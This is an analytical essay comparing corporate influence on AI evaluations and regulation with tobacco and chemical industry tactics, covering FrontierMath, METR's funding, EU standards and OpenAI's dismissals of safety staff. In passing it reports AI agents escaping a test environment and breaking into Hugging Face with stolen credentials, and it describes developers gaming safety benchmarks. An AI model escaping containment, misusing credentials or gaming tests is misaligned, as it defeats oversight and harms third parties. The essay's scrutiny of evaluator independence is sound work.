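In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that models couldn't have seen the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work. The following month it became widely known that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known this.

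Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch arranged to hold back about 50 problems as a check.

Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10 per cent. The two tests differed in ways that may explain why OpenAI's score was higher. OpenAI had probably given the model more computing power, it had used an earlier set of problems, and the released model wasn't the same as the one in the announcement. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the answers.

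Access to the answers still meets the test for capture more clearly than the funding does. If a developer trained on the answers, the benchmark would measure memory instead of mathematical skill. A much lower score on the 50 held-back problems would reveal this, but with so few problems, the check would catch only a large difference. A model that truly solves a quarter of such problems would often score anywhere between 13 and 37 per cent on 50 of them.

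In both cases the worry was that a company had made its model look more capable than it was. Tobacco companies wanted the opposite error, a measurement that made their product look less harmful. An inflated mathematics score makes a model look, if anything, more dangerous, so neither case is manufactured doubt. Both are closer to misleading advertising. Critics who think companies exaggerate AI's power would also go too far if they cited these cases as evidence of manufactured alarm, because a high mathematics score is a selling point whether or not anyone finds it frightening.

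The cases show that a company can influence an AI measurement without the public noticing, and the same methods would work on a safety test. Suppose that 27 versions of a model each give harmful answers to 5 per cent of requests, and the company tests each version on 200 requests. On average, the version with the best result will give harmful answers to only about 2 per cent of its requests. If the company publishes only that figure, it will understate the true rate by more than half, even though the test result is real. A developer that had seen a safety benchmark's questions could also train its model to refuse those questions and little else.

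### Standards and codes of practice

Tobacco companies also put a lot of money and staff into representing their interests at ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, which writes standards for ventilating buildings, while health groups largely ignored it for years. The danger was that its ventilation standard would take no account of the harm from second-hand smoke.

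Technical committees matter just as much to AI in Europe. The European Union's AI Act sets out broad duties and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for high-risk uses of AI, and the law will presume that a company complies if it follows the official standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the members of the committee writing the standards worked for companies or consultancies.

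A corporate majority on a standards committee is weak evidence of capture, because many of the people who understand the technology work for companies and these committees mostly decide by consensus. It is still a reason to ask who else could afford to take part, since a company can pay for months of meetings as a business expense and a small charity often can't.

A separate code of practice sets out how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts led the drafting and nearly a thousand participants could comment, but the developers also had their own workshops with the people in charge. Birhane and colleagues, citing critics of the code, write that it became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The developers didn't get everything they wanted. Under the final code, makers of the most advanced models are still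 expected to assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and Meta refused to sign it. The drafters may also have had their own reasons for narrowing the list of risks, since testers have no agreed way to measure a model's threat to human rights.

A standard's successive drafts are better evidence of industry influence than its list of participants. Anyone can compare the drafts with what companies and campaigners publicly asked for. If a requirement disappears after only the companies objected to it, and the new text uses their wording, they probably influenced the change. This wouldn't show that the change was wrong, because the companies may have had the better argument.

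### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure corporate influence on AI regulation more broadly. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection researchers had built in a private forum. The other 75, narrowed down from 24,629 search results, were Reuters reports from around the time of the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act.

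They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and "elusion of law", their term for ignoring laws or interpreting them contentiously. The most frequent argument in the companies' favour, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose and read the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Every article in their collection already concerned regulation and the capture of public debate, so the collection was bound to contain examples. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. One had counted a partnership between the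 AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and they agreed to drop it. Discussion can correct oversights like this, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team would get a different total.

Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers, are plainly improper. Campaigners for stricter regulation also use some of the others, including lobbying, funding research, running public campaigns and complaining of unfair rules. Birhane and colleagues applied the list only to companies and governments, so their results can't show which mechanisms are more common in capture than in ordinary politics.

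The researchers acknowledge some of the study's limits, writing that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes regulation, and that relying on Reuters may have biased the sample. In the publicity for the study, University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* and Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026) both describe all 100 articles as coming from around the summits and negotiations, but this was true only of the 75 from Reuters. The Edinburgh page does quote the researchers' admission that they can't draw a causal relationship.

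News reports are only indirect evidence of the decisions. Some of the more direct evidence is public, but much of it is available only if the venue or the company agrees to release it.

| Venue | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Editors' names, declared funding, retraction notices | Who drafted the paper, who reviewed it |
| Leaderboard | Published scores, rules for entry | How many private versions a developer tried |
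| Benchmark | The funder, if the operator names it | The contract, and who has seen the answers |
| Standards committee | Many members' names and employers, the final standard | Early drafts, consultants' other clients |
| Code of practice | Published drafts, list of signatories | What companies said in private meetings |

Birhane and colleagues want people who help make rules to declare their interests, as authors already do at many journals. For benchmarks, a useful declaration would cover who paid, who owns the questions, who has seen the answers and who can delay publication. Epoch's contract with OpenAI barred it from making such a declaration when it released FrontierMath.

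## Attacks on researchers and disputes over who pays them

Critics had good reason to ask who paid for FrontierMath. But a company can raise questions about a scientist's money, motives or character to stop people from looking at the findings. It can also speak through apparently independent groups that don't name their backers. Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine, did both.

### Syngenta and Tyrone Hayes

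Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying the herbicide atrazine in the 1990s with money from its manufacturer. He broke with the company in 2000, and two years later reported that tiny doses made some male frogs develop ovaries as well as testes. Midwestern towns later sued the manufacturer, Syngenta, over atrazine in their drinking water, and the case made hundreds of internal documents public. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, Rachel Aviv quoted notes in which the company's communications manager listed four goals, the first of which was "discredit Hayes". Ideas in the notes included having outsiders audit his work and investigating his wife.

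Syngenta's publicists also wrote opinion articles defending atrazine and found outside allies to sign them. Several newspapers printed the articles. One consultant worried that the wording of some drafts would reveal their source. The journalist Clare Howard reported in 2013 that the company kept a database of more than 130 people and groups it could call on for support. Syngenta settled the lawsuit in 2012 for $105 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

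Some criticism of Hayes was fair. He had sent Syngenta's staff crude and taunting emails, and the EPA complained that it hadn't seen the raw data from some of his experiments. In 2007 the agency concluded that atrazine did not affect frogs' sexual development, relying mainly on research that Syngenta had paid for. Auditing a disputed study is also normal, so without the notes, a request for an audit would have looked like ordinary scientific caution. The notes are damning because they show a plan to discredit Hayes, with an audit as one way to do it. Meta's staff similarly looked for academics who would disavow Jonathan Haidt.

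### Scrutiny or attack?

Asking who paid for research isn't an attack, and it matters most when readers have to take the result on trust. Any competent laboratory can repeat Hayes's experiments exposing tadpoles to atrazine, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. METR's critics therefore have more reason to ask about its funding than Syngenta, which makes atrazine, had to ask about Hayes's.

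Fair critics get the facts right, including whether a researcher took money from a company or from someone who owns its shares. They hold their allies to the same standard, say what is wrong with the findings, and disclose who pays for the criticism. Syngenta's opinion articles did not disclose who paid for them, which would have been unfair even if everything in them was true.

Failing one of these tests is only a warning sign. Angry people with no backers often get facts wrong, and few bloggers can check a technical report. But a well-advised company could pay for criticism that is accurate and looks even-handed.

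### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X warning about AI that drew 173 million views. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to pace their progress and to give evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have.

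Hostile posts about people who warn of AI's dangers multiplied within days. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the message. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do the most good they can, a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, or argued that existing liability law could replace regulation.

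All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives had generated or amplified much of the backlash. Johnston names, among others, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-linked political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the *All-In* podcast. Johnston also names Alliance for the Future, calling it a "dark-money" group (one that doesn't reveal its donors).

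The analysis shows that people with a stake in AI posted a lot of hostile messages, but not that they organised the backlash. Johnston picked accounts because they were spreading the message, so they were bound to have spread it heavily. A few dozen accounts also can't show what share of hostile posts came from the industry. The spike isn't good evidence of coordination either, since Coxon had given everyone something to react to on the same day. Posts by people who agreed with Coxon presumably rose too, but Johnston didn't count them for comparison.

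Some of the most frequent posters, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", had no known ties to the industry. A few critics on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype, an accusation the industry is unlikely to have paid them to make.

Johnston also takes a side in the dispute, since he heads the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned over OpenAI's conduct. He concedes that many well-funded groups are pushing warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism. That is more even-handed than most of the posts he collected.

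Many of the attacks ignored the findings. A Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online complains that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attacks may not have worked. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

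### Who pays METR

Other critics made specific claims about METR's money that deserve an answer. In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on Anthropic's success and concluded that it is "on Anthropic's payroll". Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, holds Anthropic shares that, by Bass's count, grew from about $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in some 16 months. Bass calls Good Ventures by far the largest funder of the organisations that study or publicise the dangers of AI, including one that subsidises journalism. On Bass's account, many of these organisations would lose their funding if Anthropic collapsed, but while it thrives they can publish more warnings, which increase the demand for evaluators.

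Such a system can distort a field without anyone lying. As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, a donor can fund researchers who already share the donor's worries, and newcomers will copy those who prosper. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this argument without accusing anyone of bad faith. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman, who led the audit of social media research, asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

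The claim that METR is on AI companies' payroll is false as it stands. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it significant free access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that this access is the main thing the companies sell and would sell for millions of dollars. That is a fair objection to calling METR financially independent, but METR has to use the models to test them.

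METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its donors. Coefficient Giving began as a vehicle for giving away Good Ventures' money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. METR's list ends with "many others", so either could still have donated. Open Philanthropy did fund the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off.

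Money could also have reached METR through a partner. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR out of a $38 million grant for Canary, a joint project with RAND. Gyges says that METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient, probably on a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof of the understanding. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* records a $10 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND for Canary in September 2025, but not whether any of it reached METR.

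Some people who invested in Anthropic also fund METR. The most direct link is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Tallinn as the source of a 2025 grant of $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching funds, which is small compared with the Canary money. Eric Schmidt invested in the same round, and his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, is on METR's list of donors. METR's page lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended Tallinn's grant, but it doesn't name Tallinn or mention either man's investment in Anthropic.

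It is less clear how these ties would bias METR's findings. Bass says METR can't risk disrupting Anthropic's growth, which should lead it to play down the danger of Anthropic's models. But Bass also says that fear of AI helps Anthropic, which should lead METR to exaggerate the danger. Bass could then dismiss a reassuring report as protecting Anthropic and a frightening one as publicity for it, so nothing METR published could count against the theory.

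METR's own account of its work is better evidence of company influence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The report acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the process. METR let any company withdraw without the public knowing, and it was slow to object to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

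Any evaluator that needs a company's permission would feel the same pressure, whoever funded it. Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic can throw METR out, and adds that an organisation of about 35 people can't keep track of one with thousands. These objections are stronger than the one about Good Ventures, because they don't depend on money that nobody has traced. But Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison of METR to a bank regulator "a malicious lie", because Amodei may have made this poor comparison sincerely.

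### Friends, spouses and job offers

METR's staff also have personal ties to the companies. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president. METR disclosed the marriage on its website, along with his resulting financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended.

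*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from a forum of twelve evaluators. It requires evaluators to disclose whether staff on an evaluation also work for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to that question. Medical and scientific journals closed this gap long ago by asking about the previous few years.

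Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is more ambiguous. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI complaining that its research was turning into advocacy, joined METR and worked on its assessment of OpenAI and the other companies. A journal would have required him to declare his former job at OpenAI, but an investigator would have to guess whether it made him too kind to the company or too harsh.

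Critics know about the job talks because METR disclosed them in its report. It has also tightened its donation rules. An older fundraising post by its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR would take donations from AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding, but it now refuses all donations from employees of the leading companies. Transluce, another evaluator, still accepts them. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Anyone who only counted disclosed ties would think an evaluator that disclosed nothing was more independent than METR or Transluce.

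Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR probably meets these conditions, since it says it takes no money from Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic for access.

### Is the alarm manufactured?

METR's funding is one part of a larger accusation that somebody is deliberately inflating fear of AI, though the accusers disagree about who. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the student-run *Stanford Review*, describes a premeditated campaign by effective altruists for government limits on AI. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*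 (Kayser-Bril, 2026) blames the AI companies. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the harm that automated systems do now.

| Critic | Who is said to gain from the alarm | Main evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Donors who want strict regulation | More than $1 billion in donations; 83% of people polled in China see more benefit than harm in AI, against 39% in the US |
| Bass | Anthropic and the groups its investors fund | Good Ventures' Anthropic shares |
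| Foundation for Freedom Online | People who want to control online speech | Experts who moved from fighting disinformation to AI |
| Wang | Effective altruists seeking influence | Campaigners' past jobs, grants and political donations |
| Kayser-Bril | Companies avoiding rules on present harms | Official documents that didn't mention catastrophe until 2023 |

Sacks took the $1 billion figure from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups. The comparison with China doesn't show what effect the money had, because the two countries differ in many ways besides their charities. The timing also counts against the theory. The donors had been spending for years, but Johnston cites polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon resigned than in the whole previous year. The money may have made people more receptive, but the resignation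 seems to have shifted opinion.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Sacks in 2025 that most people were worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the billionaires' main concerns. The *Politico* poll suggests this reply is now out of date.

Wang's best evidence is how quickly people acted after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require an off switch for AI systems. Five days later, about 1,300 employees of AI companies published an open letter on slowing down automated AI research, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode. People had evidently prepared some of this in advance, as all campaigners do. Wang traces the organisers' careers and donations in detail but produces no message or plan showing that anyone exaggerated the danger, and OpenAI disclosed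 the incident itself even though it had the most to lose from it.

Kayser-Bril also relies on timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on training more powerful models, and none of them stopped. Within months European leaders were discussing extinction, and then they weakened the AI Act. But ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had already given officials an obvious reason to think about more powerful AI. An executive who believed in the danger might also refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril himself thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret agreement among the companies. If the executives believed their own warnings, they were not manufacturing alarm, even if they were being opportunistic.

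The blogger Scott Alexander calls all the versions in which companies are behind the alarm "clearly false". The argument of Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, has three premises:

1. Experts who don't work for the big companies are as worried as those who do.
2. The company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. A corporate plot of this kind would be very stupid.

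Alexander supports the first premise with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton also left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, and Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the concern, but weaker evidence that nobody inflates it, since cigarette companies also used scientists who honestly doubted the cancer link. Many academics also have industry ties, so having no company affiliation doesn't guarantee independence.

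The second premise is well supported in Amodei's case. He was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology, and in 2017 he talked about getting rival developers to cooperate on safety. He had no product at the time, so he could hardly have been advertising one. But a sincere belief can become profitable later, as Joel Morganroth's preference for a quick way of testing heart drugs did. Investors could similarly have favoured founders whose warnings made the technology sound powerful.

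The third premise is the weakest. Alarm has hurt the companies somewhat, since it has led lawmakers to call for regulation and turned the White House against Anthropic's allies. Still, supporting regulation can help a market leader. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that put American cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, and its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A company might also misjudge how the public will react. Alexander makes a good case that Amodei and most worried researchers mean what they say, but not that companies never exaggerate for gain.

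### OpenAI's dismissals and subpoenas

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

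In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer each allegation they know of. Balesni says that senior staff supported his discussions with people at other companies about limits on hard-to-monitor models, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

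OpenAI replied that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not link the alleged misconduct to METR.

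The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, which had no precedent. Dated copies of those policies and evidence of how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information would help settle the matter, but nobody has published either. A company may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees, but its silence leaves the remaining staff unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator, and some will keep quiet even where whistleblower law protects them. The dismissals can therefore discourage criticism even if OpenAI had proper grounds for all three, and this effect alone is not evidence of OpenAI's motive.

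OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation in 2025, when it subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven. OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, said it wanted to know whether he was behind some of its critics. Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and the Midas Project both denied taking his money. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's communications about a California AI safety bill, and Johnston said it asked the Midas Project for the names of everyone the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

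Asking about Musk was legitimate, because critics secretly paid by a rival would have been a front group of the kind Syngenta used. The requests about legislation and contacts are harder to justify that way, and even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". But litigators routinely ask for more than they need, so the breadth of the requests is weak evidence that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had subpoenaed only its critics and not the nonprofits that took its side and had similar links to the case.

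### Following the words and the money

Outsiders can see when people post, what words they use and some of what political groups spend. Timing is the easiest to measure but usually the least informative, because a resignation or a break-in prompts honest and paid reactions at the same time. Shared wording can reveal more, as Syngenta's consultant feared. If several supposedly independent writers used the same odd phrase before it appeared anywhere in public, they probably had a common source. Once the phrase is public, people on X repeat it without being paid. Johnston's nine categories group posts by theme, so they don't show shared phrasing, but anyone with the posts could search for it.

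Declared spending is better, though incomplete, evidence of who is paying. American super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, must name their donors, but a donor may be another group that doesn't have to name its own. Wang could trace money from a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy to a nonprofit called Public First and then to Anthropic, because Anthropic had announced its donation. No such announcement exists for Alliance for the Future, which Johnston suspects of serving the industry.

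METR's donor list has a similar gap. It includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's but doesn't say whose money went into them. Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators can comply with AEF-1 without disclosing their donors' stakes in AI companies. METR could name its larger donors and any shares they hold in the companies it assesses, and Alliance for the Future could name its donors too, whereas Syngenta's critics got such information only through a lawsuit.

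## Safeguards that have worked in other fields

Lawsuits have exposed more manufactured doubt than any other safeguard, but usually decades after it began. Study registers, jointly funded research and expert panels can act sooner, though the evidence that they work is weaker.

### Documents released by the courts

In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of Brown & Williamson's internal papers from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts". The company sued to get them back and lost, and the university put them online. That August Minnesota sued the cigarette makers, and its lawyers sought the rest of the industry's internal files. The companies claimed legal privilege over many of them, as Meta later did with its own documents. The judge ruled that the companies had abused the privilege and ordered them to hand over about 39,000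 of the disputed documents. A settlement in May 1998 opened the files from the case to the public, and a national settlement that November required the companies to put their documents on the internet.

The papers showed what the companies had known and intended, which published studies such as Barnes and Bero's could not. Researchers also used them to trace the industry's role in the journal *Indoor and Built Environment*.

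David Michaels gave similar examples from other industries at the National Academies workshop. In 2002, on the advice of a consulting firm hired by DuPont, West Virginia set the safe level for certain perfluorinated chemicals in drinking water at 150 times the level DuPont used internally. An outside toxicologist could have argued that the state's limit was too high, but only someone with the company's papers could show that DuPont's own standard was stricter.

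In a Missouri case brought by 22 women with ovarian cancer, jurors saw documents about efforts by Johnson & Johnson and trade associations to keep the government from labelling talc products as potentially carcinogenic. The jury awarded each woman $25 million and added $4.14 billion in punitive damages, which a court later cut to about $2 billion. Michaels was an unpaid witness in the case. The documents were good evidence of what the company wanted, but they could not settle whether talc causes ovarian cancer, which scientists still dispute.

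Court-ordered disclosure exposes withheld results and hidden sponsorship, and may deter them. But it can take decades, as with the tobacco archive, which opened 44 years after the Frank Statement. It also depends on injured people who can afford to sue, and on the documents surviving. In 2002 an Australian judge threw out British American Tobacco's defence in a smoker's lawsuit after finding that the company had destroyed thousands of papers, but an appeal court reversed the ruling.

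### Registering studies before the results are in

A study register lets outsiders see what a company or researcher set out to do. Before they publish, researchers record that a trial exists and name its primary outcome, the main thing they will measure. This stops companies from hiding how many studies they ran, and it stops researchers from presenting the most flattering of many measurements as the point of the trial.

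The best-known evidence that trial registration matters comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Every trial published from 2000 on had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

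| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The harmful result in the earlier group came from the trial that exposed the dangers of the heart-rhythm drugs.

A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, which suggests that registration helped to cause the drop. If none of these twelve were among the two that succeeded on their primary outcome, researchers free to choose their outcome afterwards could have reported a benefit in 14 of the 25 trials (56 per cent), almost exactly the earlier rate.

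Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations for the drop in favourable results. About the same share of later trials compared the treatment with a placebo (64 per cent, against 60 per cent of earlier ones), so tougher comparisons do not explain it. Companies still contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. But two other changes could explain part of the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop.

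Their caution is justified, because their own tables give further reason for doubt. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, when the American register opened. Many must have registered after they had started, so registration could have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end but could hardly have shaped the original design.

Outcome switching also can't easily explain all the earlier successes. If a treatment does nothing, each independent outcome has about a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit, so researchers would need to choose from about 33 such outcomes to report a benefit 57 per cent of the time. Five of the earlier trials found that the treatment significantly reduced deaths, and at most one of the later trials did. Deaths from all causes are hard to redefine, so some of the earlier treatments probably worked better.

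Other large trials suggest that neither rate is typical. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, an analysis of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

Registration has gaps even in medicine. American law requires many trials to report their results on the register within a year of finishing, but a study published in *The Lancet* in 2020 found that only about 41 per cent had done so on time. Researchers can also depart from their registered plans, and a company can register a study too weak to detect a harm and then follow the plan exactly. If lawyers stop a study before it begins, as Meta's lawyers apparently tried to do, the register has no record of it.

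### The Six Cities reanalysis

In the 1970s American carmakers and the EPA both did research on the health effects of exhaust, largely to use against each other. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls this "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research body that they fund about equally. Greenbaum was its president for many years. Neither side chooses the studies, and the institute publishes all the results, which is meant to prevent selective funding and withheld results.

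Its hardest test came from two studies that had linked air pollution to early death. In the Six Cities study, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17 per cent difference. When the EPA relied partly on these results in 1997 to set new limits on fine particles, industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Some critics also raised reasonable scientific objections, for example that people in dirtier cities might smoke more or exercise less.

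Harvard and the cancer society asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it worked:

1. The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It ruled out anyone affiliated with the original studies, but not everyone who had spoken publicly about the new limits.
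2. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The experts considered conflicts of interest on both sides, including campaigning over the limits and close collaboration with the original researchers, and recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski.
3. All the parties signed an agreement giving the team the original data under strict confidentiality. The team presented its plan for public comment.
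4. Auditors checked a sample of the records. The team then tried to reproduce the published results and tested whether different methods would change them.
5. A separate panel reviewed the work, and the original researchers could publish comments on it but took no part in the analysis.

The team found a 28 per cent difference in mortality between the most and least polluted of the Six Cities, against the original 26, and 18 per cent in the cancer society data, against 17. Adding exercise, marital status and other personal details made little difference. But the association weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities, or for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities data it also fell substantially when the team accounted for the general decline in pollution over time, though it did not disappear. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might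 be responsible. The reanalysis therefore supported the main finding while giving the critics some of what they had asked for.

Access to data alone would not have achieved this. Michaels told the National Academies workshop that the diesel industry's consultants got federal data on miners exposed to diesel exhaust by using a data-access law that the tobacco industry had designed. The original researchers had linked the exhaust to lung cancer, and the consultants reanalysed the data to make the link disappear. An honest critic might also have tried different assumptions, but the diesel companies chose both the analysts and the question. In the Six Cities case, neither the companies nor Harvard chose the analysts.

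The dispute continued after the reanalysis. Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA in 2017, revived the complaint about "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. That year Harvard researchers studying Medicare records found higher death rates from fine particles, even where pollution was below the national limit. Enstrom (2018) reported no robust relationship between the two in the cancer society data and supported the EPA's proposal to restrict studies whose data weren't public. The reanalysis still gave regulators and undecided readers a good answer to the first objections.

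### Three organisations that claimed to be independent

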